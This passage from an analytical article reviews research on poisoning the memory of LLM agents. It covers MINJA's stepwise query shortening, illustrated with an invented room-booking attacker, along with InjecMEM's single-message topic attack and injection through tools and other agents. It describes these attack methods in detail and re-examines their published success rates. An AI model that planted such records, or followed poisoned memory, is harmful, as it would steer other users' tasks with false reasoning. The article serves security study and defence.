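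This produces the right response, but the query stored with it still contains the whole indication prompt, which corresponds to the score of 0.60 in the invented example. Mara has to remove the added text while keeping the response it produced.

Progressive shortening does this gradually. If the indication prompt consists of the statements r1 to rn, the attacker submits the following queries in order:

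p0 = [qv, r1, r2, …, rn]

p1 = [qv, r1, r2, …, rn−1]

…

pn = qv

In each round, the attacker submits the current version of the query, and the agent retrieves the most similar records from its bank. These probably include the record from the previous round, because its query differs by only one statement. The agent then answers with that record in its prompt as a demonstration. If the answer contains both the bridging step and the reasoning about the target, the query and answer go into the bank. The attacker then deletes the last of the remaining statements and submits the query again.

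Suppose Mara's indication prompt has three parts. The first asserts a false connection between the rooms, the second concludes that requests for Cedar should be treated as requests for Birch, and the third tells the agent which room to book. She would need four rounds:

| Round | What accompanies Mara's request for Cedar | Where the agent gets the idea of booking Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three parts | Mara's text |
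| 2 | The connection and the conclusion | Mara's text, with the first record showing the last step |
| 3 | The connection alone | Mara's text, with two records showing what follows from it |
| 4 | Nothing | The stored records alone |

In the fourth round, the agent receives an ordinary request for Cedar. It finds three recent examples in which almost the same request led to Birch and follows them, repeating a connection that Mara no longer mentions. It then stores in the bank the record she wanted, a plain request for Cedar with a response that books Birch. Nothing in the query shows that anyone suggested Birch. Mara then repeats the process with requests for other days and times.

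She removes the last part first because it is the easiest for the agent to supply. Once the agent believes that Birch has taken Cedar's place, it can infer which room to book. It can't infer the false connection itself from a plain request, so that deletion is the hardest. She leaves it until last, when the agent has several records to use as examples. Shortening the query in stages also makes the earlier record easy to retrieve when Mara submits the next version. In the invented embeddings, the long version has a similarity of 0.96 to the version with one false sentence, but only 0.60 to the plain request.

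The process leaves traces. Mara can't delete anything, so the records from the first three rounds stay in the bank with her false statements in them. They are less likely to reach Tom's prompt, but an administrator who read the bank would find them. The agent also carries out the task each time, which leaves Mara with four bookings for Birch that she has to cancel. In Dong and colleagues' shopping example, each interaction ends with the agent pressing the button to buy. Their shop is a simulation, but in a real shop the attacker would have to pay for the products or cancel the orders, and either would leave evidence.

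Some agents choose records without embeddings, perhaps by asking a language model to pick the relevant ones. Dong and colleagues expect the attack to work on these agents too, since the record from the previous round would still be the most relevant. They give no measurements for this case.

Like MINJA, the earlier attack PANDORA uses several queries. It splits a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, so that a group of agents ends up doing something they would have refused to do. Its effect is limited to that conversation. MINJA's queries, by contrast, are nearly identical to one another and are meant to change what the agent later does for another user.

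### A storage rule that the attacker can satisfy

Each round helps the next only if the agent keeps the record. RAP, the shopping agent, keeps an interaction only if it succeeded, and in the experiments the user judged whether it had. Dong and colleagues consider this reasonable because a shopper can easily see whether the agent has bought the right thing. But in one of their examples, the agent receives a request for a child's toothbrush and buys dental floss picks. The attacker wanted that purchase and reports a success, though an honest shopper would report a failure.

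EHRAgent and the question-answering agent kept every interaction. Dong and colleagues say this is because users of these agents cannot judge the outcome. A clinician asks for a patient's first recorded weight, for example, because she doesn't know it. The agents therefore have no check in the situations where users would find an error hardest to see. Keeping everything may be a looser rule than EHRAgent's designers intended, since Dong and colleagues describe the agent as normally learning from earlier successful interactions, which suggests some selection.

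Keeping everything also has a disadvantage for the attacker. If a round fails and the agent books Cedar after all, the bank gains an accurate record of a Cedar request, which makes the next round harder and helps Tom. Under RAP's rule, the attacker can mark such a result as a failure and keep it out, so the check meant to protect the bank lets her choose which of her own records go in. Dong and colleagues' printed algorithm stores only the responses the attacker wants, which fits RAP. They do not explain what happened to failed rounds in the two agents that store everything, but there were so few that their handling can hardly have affected the results.

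A rule would be harder to satisfy if the verdict came from someone other than the record's author. Xiong and colleagues used a strict evaluator on EHRAgent that compared each answer with a key, and it would reject a Birch booking for a Cedar request. A room-booking agent could imitate it by checking that it booked the room the user named. But agents sometimes have a good reason to substitute a room, such as when the first one is closed for repairs, and a bridging step looks like such a reason. Mara's record may pass if the check accepts explanations, but if it doesn't, the bank loses useful records of how the agent handled real closures.

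How readily an agent stores things also matters beyond these three systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tests several classes of memory attack on a common benchmark and finds that agents designed to write and retrieve memory more aggressively are easier to exploit.

### How often injection succeeded

Dong and colleagues measure this stage with the injection success rate (ISR), the share of attack queries to which the agent responds with the intended false reasoning. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages and the number of queries they used.

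| Agent and data | Model | Successful injections | ISR | Lowest ISR for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 129 of 135 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 133 of 135 | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4 | 130 of 135 | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4o | 134 of 135 | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |
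| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |

They give the average as 98.2 per cent. The ISR was also 100 per cent with the question-answering agent running on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. They also tried the much weaker Llama-2-7B, but it answered only 19.3 and 17.1 per cent of two sets of questions correctly, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They concluded that attacking an agent that cannot do its job reveals little.

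Later papers often quote the injection rate. For example, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes MINJA as an attack with an injection success rate of over 95 per cent. This figure is easy to misread because it counts reasoning that the agent produced in the attacker's own session, before any other user's agent had retrieved the record. Victims' queries went wrong at a lower rate in all six tests.

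The attacker also has advantages during injection that disappear afterwards. She chooses the wording of every query, and each one closely resembles the last, so the agent keeps retrieving her own earlier records. Dong and colleagues think this is probably why injection succeeds more often than the attack as a whole. The similarity can occasionally make injection less successful. For one pair of products, the ISR was slightly below the later success rate. They suggest that when the demonstrations are almost identical, the model may attend to small differences in their form and miss the reasoning it is supposed to copy.

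The memory banks in these tests were small, which probably helped the attack. EHRAgent started with four benign records and the other two agents with none. The researchers then mixed the attack queries at random with benign ones from simulated regular users, 50 for EHRAgent and RAP and 30 for the question-answering agent. If every round on eICU left a record, 15 attack queries with six rounds each would have produced 90 planted records against 54 benign ones, and few real services would have one user supplying most of the memory.

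To test whether benign queries interfere with the attack, Dong and colleagues varied how many there were, using three pairs for each dataset. The table gives the ISR in per cent.

| Data | 25 benign queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 82.2 |
| eICU | 95.6 | 95.6 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| Online shop | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

They write that the ISR exceeded 90 per cent regardless of the number of benign queries, but their own figure for MIMIC-III with 100 benign queries is 82.2 per cent. The questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar, often differing only in the patient's number. A question about another patient can therefore resemble the attacker's plain query more closely than her own earlier query does, because hers still has a false sentence attached. Additional benign queries would then push her records out of the few included in the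 prompt. This would explain why injection became harder on MIMIC-III and hardly changed on the other two datasets, where queries vary more. A service with many users would receive far more than 100 queries, and the experiment gives no basis for estimating the rate in a memory bank with thousands of records.

An earlier attacker can also make a later one less successful. When a second attacker with a different pair of terms followed the first, the second attacker's ISR was 93.3 per cent on MIMIC-III and 86.7 per cent on eICU, compared with 100 per cent on both when working alone. Dong and colleagues think the first attacker's records displaced more useful ones. But the two-attacker test also involved 100 benign records, while the single-attacker figures match the main experiment, which used 50, so some of the decline may come from the larger bank.

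The number of attack queries did not clearly affect injection. With 10, 15 or 20 different queries for each pair, and the number of benign queries adjusted in proportion, the ISR stayed between 93.3 and 100 per cent on both medical datasets.

### How much gradual shortening adds

Dong and colleagues also recorded the ISR at each step of the shortening, from the query with the complete indication prompt to the plain query.

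| Agent and data | Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | – |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 95.9 |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

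The first column may be the most worrying, because the agents almost always adopted the false connection when the user stated it openly. The later columns show that they rarely lost it as the text was removed. In both medical tests, the only failures came at the final step. The GPT-4 shopping agent's largest fall came there too, as expected if the false connection is the hardest part for agents to do without. The figures for the last step should match the ISR in the main results, but they don't quite. On MIMIC-III, the figure is 99.3 per cent here and 95.6 per cent there, and the paper does not explain the difference.

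These figures show that gradual shortening works, but not that the attacker needs it. To test that, Dong and colleagues ran the attack on three pairs of drugs from eICU with the usual number of rounds, with fewer rounds, and without gradual shortening. The counts are again calculated from their percentages.

| Version of the attack | ISR | Later victim queries that followed the false reasoning |
|---|---|---|
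| Full shortening | 93.3% (42 of 45) | 87.8% (79 of 90) |
| Fewer rounds | 80.0% (36 of 45) | 87.8% (79 of 90) |
| No shortening | 75.6% (34 of 45) | 82.2% (74 of 90) |

The paper does not define the last version. The attacker may keep the full indication prompt in the query, or she may submit it once and then switch straight to the plain query. The second reading fits the other results better. On eICU, the agent adopted the false reasoning every time the full prompt was present, so an attacker who never removed it should have scored close to 100 per cent. If the second reading is right, the agent kept the false reasoning in about three cases out of four when the attacker removed the whole prompt at once.

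Full shortening raised the ISR by about 18 percentage points. The success rate against later victims rose by less than 6 points, and going from fewer rounds to the full number did not change it. This makes sense if a few planted records are enough to mislead a victim's agent. Even without shortening, the attacker got about 11 successful injections for each pair of drugs, and the agent retrieves only a handful of records for any one query, so adding a few more to the memory bank would often make no difference.

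The samples are small, and results vary between runs. In the main experiment, the same three pairs with the same full shortening averaged an ISR of 97.8 per cent, against 93.3 here. Nothing was deliberately changed between the two, yet the difference of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the whole effect on later victims. The test also covers only one dataset, and gradual shortening might matter more on MIMIC-III, where benign questions compete more strongly.

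So gradual shortening seems to make injection more reliable without being essential. Mara can see from each confirmation which room the agent has booked, so if a direct jump fails, she can try again. She would need only a few more queries with a success rate of 76 per cent than with one of 93 per cent. A company that watched for long runs of nearly identical requests might catch her if she shortened them gradually, but it would be less likely to notice the two requests that a direct jump requires. Later attacks need only a single interaction.

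## Whether other users' agents retrieve and follow the planted records

Once Mara's records are in the memory bank, two more things have to happen before Tom gets the wrong room. One of her records has to be among the few that the agent retrieves for his request, and the model then has to imitate it. Let R be the event that at least one planted record reaches Tom's prompt, and F the event that the agent follows the false reasoning. If the agent would never book Birch without such a record, then

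Pr[F] = Pr[R] × Pr[F | R]

Most studies report only the attack success rate (ASR), which combines how often the agent retrieves a planted record with how often it follows one it has retrieved. An ASR of 30 per cent could mean that the agent always retrieves a planted record and follows it three times in ten, or that it retrieves one three times in ten and always follows it. The difference matters to an operator because adding legitimate records mainly makes retrieval less likely, while using a model that scrutinises records more closely makes the agent less likely to follow what it retrieves.

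### Competition for places in the prompt

A crude calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that every record in the bank is equally similar to Tom's request, so that the agent in effect draws k records at random. With P planted and B honest records, the chance of drawing at least one planted record is

Pr[R] = 1 − C(B, k) / C(B + P, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k records are honest. For k = 4, with 15 planted and 45 honest records, it is 148,995 / 487,635, or 0.31, so a planted record reaches the prompt about 69 per cent of the time. With the same 15 planted records and 285 honest ones, the chance is about 19 per cent.

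This formula is exact only for a system that draws records at random, as one of Sharma's defences does. Ordinary top-k retrieval always returns the same records for the same request and bank. It retrieves Mara's closest record if fewer than k honest records are closer to Tom's request, however large the bank is.

She also chose her records to be close to Tom's request. They are plain requests that contain the word "Cedar", so most honest records in the bank, which are about catering or other rooms, are less close. The table assumes that each honest record has a small, independent chance of being closer than her best one, and compares this case with the random draw, again for k = 4.

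| Honest records in the bank | Random draw, 15 planted records | 1 honest record in 100 is closer | 1 honest record in 1,000 is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 285 | 19% | 68% | over 99% |
| 2,985 | 2% | almost 0% | 65% |

The random draw understates Mara's chances in a small bank and can overstate them in a large one. A bank can grow by thousands of catering questions without protecting Tom at all, but four honest requests for Cedar that closely match his wording would completely prevent his agent from retrieving Mara's records. A bank's safety therefore depends less on its total size than on how many honest records resemble the victim's query, and a popular room has many more of these than one nobody has booked before.

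### The success rates of the original attack

Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, data and model, each with nine pairs of victim and target terms. After the injection phase for each pair, they gave the agent 30 new queries containing the victim term, or 10 for the question-answering agent. They counted a success when the response contained the intended false reasoning. To look for side effects, they also compared the agent's performance with and without the attack on queries that lacked the victim term. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

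| Agent and data | Model | Victim queries that followed the false reasoning | ASR | Range across pairs | Change on unrelated tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 154 of 270 | 57.0% | 43.3–76.7% | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 243 of 270 | 90.0% | 86.7–96.7% | 0.0 |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4 | 209 of 270 | 77.4% | 56.7–96.7% | −1.5 |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4o | 267 of 270 | 98.9% | 93.3–100% | −0.7 |
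| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 62 of 90 | 68.9% | 40–100% | −10.0 |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 62 of 90 | 68.9% | 30–100% | −10.0 |

The reported average of the six rates is 76.8 per cent, but individual rates range from little more than half of the queries about hospital patients to nearly all of the shopping requests on GPT-4o.

The two shopping results suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. GPT-4o followed the false reasoning in more of the victim queries than GPT-4 did, by 21 percentage points, although both agents used the same shop and encoder, retrieved three records, and had about the same injection success rate. Each agent wrote its own records, so the memory banks weren't identical, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o imitates retrieved records more readily. A more capable model did not make the question-answering agent safer either. Its ASR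 was over 90 per cent with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, more than 20 points higher than with GPT-4, although Dong and colleagues describe the two results as closely matching.

The differences between pairs appear to be real. Dong and colleagues repeated the tests three times for three pairs, with 18 queries in each run. The standard deviation of each pair's ASR was below 3 points on the shopping agent and below 6 on the question-answering agent. Some victim terms are therefore much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who can choose among several victims could do better than average.

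The attack hardly affected the medical and shopping agents' performance on unrelated tasks. Results for individual pairs fell by as much as 13 points and rose by as much as 10, but with 30 queries those changes amount to only four and three answers respectively, and they largely cancelled out. This helps the attacker, because users who never mention the victim term have no reason to complain.

The question-answering agent lost 10 points on unrelated questions. Dong and colleagues blame a shortage of benign examples, since on average only 3.2 of the five records retrieved for these questions were benign. With eight records in the prompt, the loss shrank to 4.4 points. But with no examples, the agent answered about 92 per cent of the same questions correctly, so it can hardly have needed the benign ones. The other one or two of the five records were planted, and each showed the agent moving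 its answer four letters along the alphabet. The agent may have copied that rule in some questions that didn't contain the victim term. If so, a planted record can affect more people than the attacker intended.

The ASR on EHRAgent stayed stable across six embedding models, so the attack does not depend on one particular encoder. Dong and colleagues also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to each number in the embeddings. For three pairs on the GPT-4o shopping agent, the ASR fell only from 97.8 to 95.6 per cent. This was a mild test on the agent where the attack already worked best. If an embedding of 384 numbers has length 1, it keeps a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to its original after such a change, so the noise can reorder only records whose scores were already close.

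The third test ran the attack on a bank that an earlier attacker had poisoned with a different pair of terms. The later attacker's ASR was 30 per cent on MIMIC-III, compared with 50 per cent for the same pair in a clean bank, and 70 per cent on eICU, compared with 86.7 per cent. The test used one pair and 30 queries for each dataset, so the differences are six and five answers. As with the injection rates in this test, extra benign records, rather than the earlier attack, may have caused part of the decline.

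### What the test banks contained

These success rates come from memory banks in which the attacker had written most of the records. She submitted 15 queries on eICU and in the shop, then resubmitted each in five shortened versions, for a total of 90 submissions in each case. On MIMIC-III she used four shortened versions, for a total of 75. Regular users submitted 50 queries in each of the three cases. For the question-answering agent, the attacker made 60 submissions and regular users made 30.

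Dong and colleagues' published algorithm appears to start only after the first deletion, which would mean one fewer submission per query. But their step-by-step results list five steps for MIMIC-III and six for the other two datasets, so 75 and 90 submissions are the better figures. EHRAgent stored everything and began with four benign records, so if each submission left a record, the attacker's records made up 58 per cent of the memory bank on MIMIC-III and 63 per cent on eICU. Even a random draw of four records would then include a planted one 97 or 98 per cent of the time.

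The benign queries also had nothing to do with the victim term. In the office, this would mean that only Mara had ever asked for Cedar in the bank's records, so Tom's request would find her records and no honest ones about that room. This does happen, for example with a newly admitted patient or a product that has just gone on sale. But a patient who has been in hospital for a week would probably already have several honest records, and the main experiment leaves such records out.

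Dong and colleagues tested part of this problem by varying the number of benign queries, with 90 victim queries for each dataset. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Data and model | 25 benign queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | 68.9 | 61.1 | 44.4 | 31.1 |
| eICU, GPT-4 | 95.6 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| Online shop, GPT-4o | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.8 |

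The ASR fell by more than half on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80 per cent on the other two. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the short, similar questions in MIMIC-III. Often only the patient's number differs, and an encoder that represents meaning is unlikely to place two arbitrary numbers far apart. A benign question about the wrong patient can therefore be closer to the victim's query than a planted question about the right one. Drug and product names do carry meaning, so planted records containing them stay close to queries that mention them.

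Under this explanation, the victim term protects the attacker's records from competition only if the term strongly affects the embedding. A room name like "Cedar" probably would, but "4.17" might have a weaker effect in a building where every room has a number, as with the patients in MIMIC-III.

Part of the fall in ASR occurred because injection also became harder on MIMIC-III, so the bank with 100 benign queries contained fewer successful planted records to retrieve. But the ASR fell by 38 points, much more than the 18-point fall in the injection success rate.

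The high rates for eICU and the shop are weaker evidence than they look, because even with 100 benign queries the attacker's submissions made up nearly half of each memory bank, and all the additional queries were again unrelated to the victim term. The experiment shows that a moderate amount of unrelated material does not displace the planted records in these two settings, but it did not test them against honest records about the same drug or product.

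### A re-test with honest records about the victim

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They repeated the attack on a health-records agent with two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care, and wrote 50 versions of the indication prompt. For each version, the attacker submitted two queries with a longer and a shorter form of the false explanation. The researchers then asked the plain question and checked whether the agent used the other patient's data.

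The first test used an empty memory bank. The next used a bank with six honest records, four of them general health questions and two of them other questions about the victim. Other tests raised the number of attack queries from two to four, and then let the agent retrieve more records.

| Bank before the attack | Attack queries | Records retrieved, at most | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B |
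|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six honest records | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six honest records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

Six legitimate records reduced the attack's success rate from more than half to almost zero. Doubling the number of attack queries did not restore the rate, but retrieving more records partly did.

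The GPT-4o-mini results make it possible to estimate retrieval and imitation separately. When the bank started empty, the attacker's two records were the only ones in the prompt, and the agent followed them 62 per cent of the time. When the bank held six honest records and four planted ones, the agent followed the planted records 38 per cent of the time. If the researchers reset the bank between versions, retrieving ten records would have put the whole bank into the prompt, so the planted records would always have been retrieved. The 24-point difference would then be the effect of honest examples in the same prompt.

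When the agent retrieved only three records, the ASR fell from 38 to 6 per cent, and most of that fall must come from the agent retrieving planted records less often. The injection success rates that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini support this. They were 26 per cent with three records retrieved, 50 per cent with five and 100 per cent with ten, and the researchers attribute the low rates to the agent's failure to select the malicious records. If so, the agent followed a planted record in 23, 40 and 38 per cent, respectively, of the cases in which it retrieved one. Honest records thus protected the victim by taking up places in the prompt and by showing the model the correct patient number when a planted record was retrieved anyway.

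Llama's injection success rate stayed above 93 per cent throughout, even when the attack success rate was zero. The paper describes this model's injections as entering the memory bank but rarely influencing an answer, so the injection success rate seems to mean something different here and can't be used for the same calculation.

The retrieval method probably made the protection look stronger than it was. This agent compared queries by Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose Tom asks the agent to "book Cedar for Thursday at ten". A colleague's earlier request to "book Cedar for Friday at two" is six edits away. A request from Mara in exactly Tom's words, followed by a false sentence of 40 characters, is at least 40 edits away, although an encoder might still score it as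 very similar.

This matters because the attacker's stored queries in the re-test all contained some of the false explanation, which puts them at a disadvantage under edit distance. In the original attack, she also submits the plain query herself, and she wants the victim's agent to find the resulting record. In the re-test, the plain query came only at the end, as the victim's question. It helped the attacker that the victim asked exactly her question, whereas victims in the experiments by Dong and colleagues asked different ones.

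The test also used only one pair of patients and one question, so it can't show how much results vary, and both models are small. Some of the percentages are hard to reconcile with 50 versions of the prompt, which should give only multiples of two per cent. The paper names MIMIC-III as its data source, but the patient numbers are in eICU's format, so it is unclear which of the original results is the right comparison.

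Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that an attack on a hospital system with millions of records would be very difficult. Their results suggest it would be harder than in their test, but don't show that it would be very difficult, because they tested only six records and most of the hospital's records would be irrelevant to the victim's question. A stronger test would carry the shortening through to the plain query, use embeddings for retrieval, and vary the number of honest records about the victim separately from the size of the memory bank.

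TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, mixes up the two studies. It credits MINJA with injection success above 95 per cent and attack success above 70 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models in the re-test. Dong and colleagues obtained their main results with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran smaller tests on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-2-7B. In the re-test, attack success never reached 70 per cent on GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemini appeared only in the experiments on defences. Attack success was also below 70 per cent in three of the six original settings. TechRadar does add that the numbers might be optimistic. Sharma makes a similar mistake in the research literature, attributing MINJA's results to GPT-4 and Claude, although Dong and colleagues did not test Claude.

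### Results on newer models

Sharma ran his own query-only attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, a more recent model than those in the original study. The agent answered questions about an invented company's policies from a store of 20 legitimate records. In each trial, the attacker made a false claim in conversation, the agent wrote it to memory, and a later user asked about the same policy. The planted record reached the retrieved pool in every trial, as expected when the pool had room for 20 records and the store held barely more. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the agent repeats a false claim once it has retrieved it. Without a defence, it did so in 65.3 per cent of 150 trials.

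It resisted in three of the 15 scenarios, including one on approved vendors, and Sharma attributes this to the false claims being implausible. Plausibility may matter less for MINJA's records, which present the false connection as reasoning the agent has already accepted. The scenarios were synthetic, and each had a single false claim, so the difference between scenarios may depend on how Sharma phrased each claim.

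*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, reports separately how often agents running on several 2026 models retrieve planted text and how often they do what the attacker wants. It plants optimised text in the first of a series of sessions, rather than using MINJA, and gives every model the same text for each memory system and type of task. With the memory system Letta, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the text on every later task but did what the attacker wanted on only 15 per cent of them. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved it on 72 per cent of tasks and did what the attacker wanted on 46 per cent. For an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini with another memory system, Graphiti, the figures were 38 per cent and 0.3 per cent.

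The GPT-5.6-Luna agent carried out the attacker's instructions three times as often as the GLM agent, although the GLM agent had the highest retrieval rate of the three. Measuring only retrieval would therefore wrongly rank the GLM agent as the most vulnerable. Both the language model and the memory components changed between these runs, so the results don't isolate the model's own resistance.

Few results have been published for MINJA itself on models from 2026. In *MIND*, which proposes a defence, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran MINJA on MMLU questions with DeepSeek-V4 and three older or smaller models. The agents retrieved five records at a time. The table shows the results without any defence, averaged over nine combinations of task and victim and three repetitions.

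| Model | Injection success rate | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 17.7% |

Liu and colleagues label the last column an attack success rate, but it counts any wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes. Qwen3-8B adopted the false reasoning in only 3 per cent of cases but still got nearly 18 per cent of its answers wrong. The column therefore isn't comparable with the attack success rate of 68.9 per cent that Dong and colleagues measured on MMLU. For DeepSeek-V4, a rough correction is possible. When a filter blocked almost all of the false reasoning, the agent still got 7.6 per cent of its answers wrong, so the attack may account for about 21 of the 29 percentage points. Injection remained easy on this model, but it damaged final answers much less than the injection rate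 would suggest.

The lowest figure comes from *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), which compared MINJA with a new attack called MemHarm. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools, MINJA succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5.7 per cent of cases (±3.8 points). MINJA's indication prompts were written for particular datasets, and researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune older ones to an unfamiliar benchmark. MemHarm succeeded against the same model in 58.3 per cent of cases, so the low rate for MINJA does not mean that the model ignores poisoned memory in general. Neither this test nor the one on DeepSeek-V4 repeats the original medical or shopping attacks, so neither measures how often a 2026 model would return the wrong patient's data.

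## Injection in a single interaction, through shared content and through tools

MINJA takes 60 to 90 submissions for each pair of victim and target terms, and it is aimed at users who mention the victim term. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. The attacker sends one message, which can affect later questions on a whole topic such as health or finance. Unlike MINJA, the attack requires the weights of the language model behind the agent, or of a closely related model.

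### One message aimed at a topic

One part of the message makes the agent retrieve the record when the topic comes up again, and the other steers the model's answer once the record is in the prompt.

The main tests used MemoryOS, a memory system that always puts the latest exchanges in the prompt and sorts older ones into groups by topic. To decide whether an exchange p belongs in a group with the summary s, MemoryOS combines two measures:

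sim(p, s) = λ · cos(a, b) + (1 − λ) · J(p, s)

Here a and b are the embeddings of the exchange and the summary, and λ sets the balance between the two measures. J is the number of keywords that p and s share, divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. If one has "room", "booking" and "Thursday" and the other has "room", "booking" and "projector", they share two keywords out of four, so J is 0.5. When a question arrives, MemoryOS selects the groups that match it best, and then the best-matching exchanges within them.

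If Mara wanted to affect every question about meeting rooms, she would have to do it without knowing how her colleagues would word them. Tian and colleagues handled this by starting the message with a broad description of the topic, which overlaps a little with most questions about it. They tested this on 19 topics, each time planting a single record in a memory full of mixed conversations and then adding more conversations on other topics. The table shows the percentage of questions on the target topic for which the agent retrieved the planted record.

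| First part of the message | First question | First 10 questions | First 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph on the topic | 58.1 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| Broad description of the topic | 61.4 | 42.6 | 35.4 |

The broad description made little difference at first, but the agent kept retrieving it for much longer. Each column also counts the questions from earlier columns, which hides some of the decline. From the 11th question to the 50th, the agent retrieved the broad record about 34 per cent of the time and the ordinary paragraph about 5 per cent. The added conversations were on other topics, so the records retrieved instead probably came from the test questions, which the agent would have stored as it answered them. A busy office would produce such competing records every day.

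An automated search produces the second part of the message. It makes small changes to a short string and keeps those that make the model more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer, whatever the length of the prompt and wherever the string appears in it. The search uses the model's internal calculations, so the attacker needs the weights. When the agent retrieved the record, it gave the chosen answer 76.6 per cent of the time. A plain instruction, a set of false examples and a string tuned on a single prompt never worked.

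Tian and colleagues report an overall success rate of 35.6 per cent on MemoryOS, which is 76.6 per cent of an average retrieval rate of 46.5 per cent. That average matches the mean of the three retrieval rates for the broad description, so it weights the first question as heavily as the first fifty combined. If the model followed the record equally often throughout, the overall rate over fifty questions would be about 27 per cent.

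On MemGPT, another memory system, the attack's overall success rate was 18.1 per cent. The researchers reused the string they had made for MemoryOS, although MemGPT arranges retrieved memories differently. When they filled MemoryOS with real ChatGPT users' conversations instead of invented conversations, the attack succeeded on 46.0 per cent of first questions about health and 40.7 per cent of those about finance.

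Whether the string works depends heavily on the model. Strings made separately for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B worked in 70 to 78 per cent of retrievals. The Qwen string still worked after light retraining of the same model, but it failed every time on the smaller 3B and larger 14B versions. A string made for two sizes of Qwen at once worked on those versions in 37 and 64 per cent of retrievals, and one made for Qwen and Mistral never worked on Llama. All the models tested have public weights, so the results do not show that the attack would work on an agent built on a closed model.

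The count of one interaction also excludes preparation. To build realistic practice prompts, Tian and colleagues first got an agent to reveal how it lays out its memories. An attacker could do this on a private copy of public software, but would need to send at least one more query to a company's own agent.

The chosen answer in these tests was an insulting refusal to help, which the researchers picked because it gives no dangerous advice and makes success easy to count. But any user would notice it, so the experiment measures control over the answer, not whether users would believe a false one.

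These tests also don't show whether an attack can cross from one user to another. Tian and colleagues write of "benign users" who ask the later questions, but they used one store throughout and no separate accounts. If a company put everyone's exchanges into such a store, the retrieval formula would work the same way for Tom's question as for Mara's. The attack would then probably reach him, although nobody has measured this.

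### Text from tools and other agents

An attacker may not need to talk to the agent. Tian and colleagues give the example of a compromised email tool that returns a hostile message, which the agent then stores. Repairing the tool doesn't remove the stored message from the agent's memory.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared three routes into memory: a user's message, a tool's output and a message from another agent. They ran ten language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the same memory pipeline on 1,227 hand-checked cases. Each case has harmless background, a hostile text for the agent to store, and a later task with one correct and one corrupted answer. The models answered 94.4 per cent of the tasks correctly when there was no hostile text in memory. With hostile text in memory and no defence, they gave the corrupted answer in 62.6 per cent of cases, ranging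 from 54.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 66.9 per cent for GPT-5.

The planted records caused these answers. When the researchers removed the records from the prompt and repeated the task, between 89 and 96 per cent of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the type of attack.

An openly false record worked least often, in 45.4 per cent of cases. Splitting the claim among several records that each looked plausible worked in 51.7 per cent, even though the agent retrieved only three records and usually needed all the pieces. Records that apply only in certain situations worked in 76.7 per cent. In the booking example, such a record might apply only to meetings with clients, so it would have no effect on most days and an administrator would have little reason to suspect it.

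Gao and colleagues also varied the form of the memory. The table gives the average share of corrupted answers across the ten models.

| What varied | Version | Corrupted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Route into memory | User's message | 60.6% |
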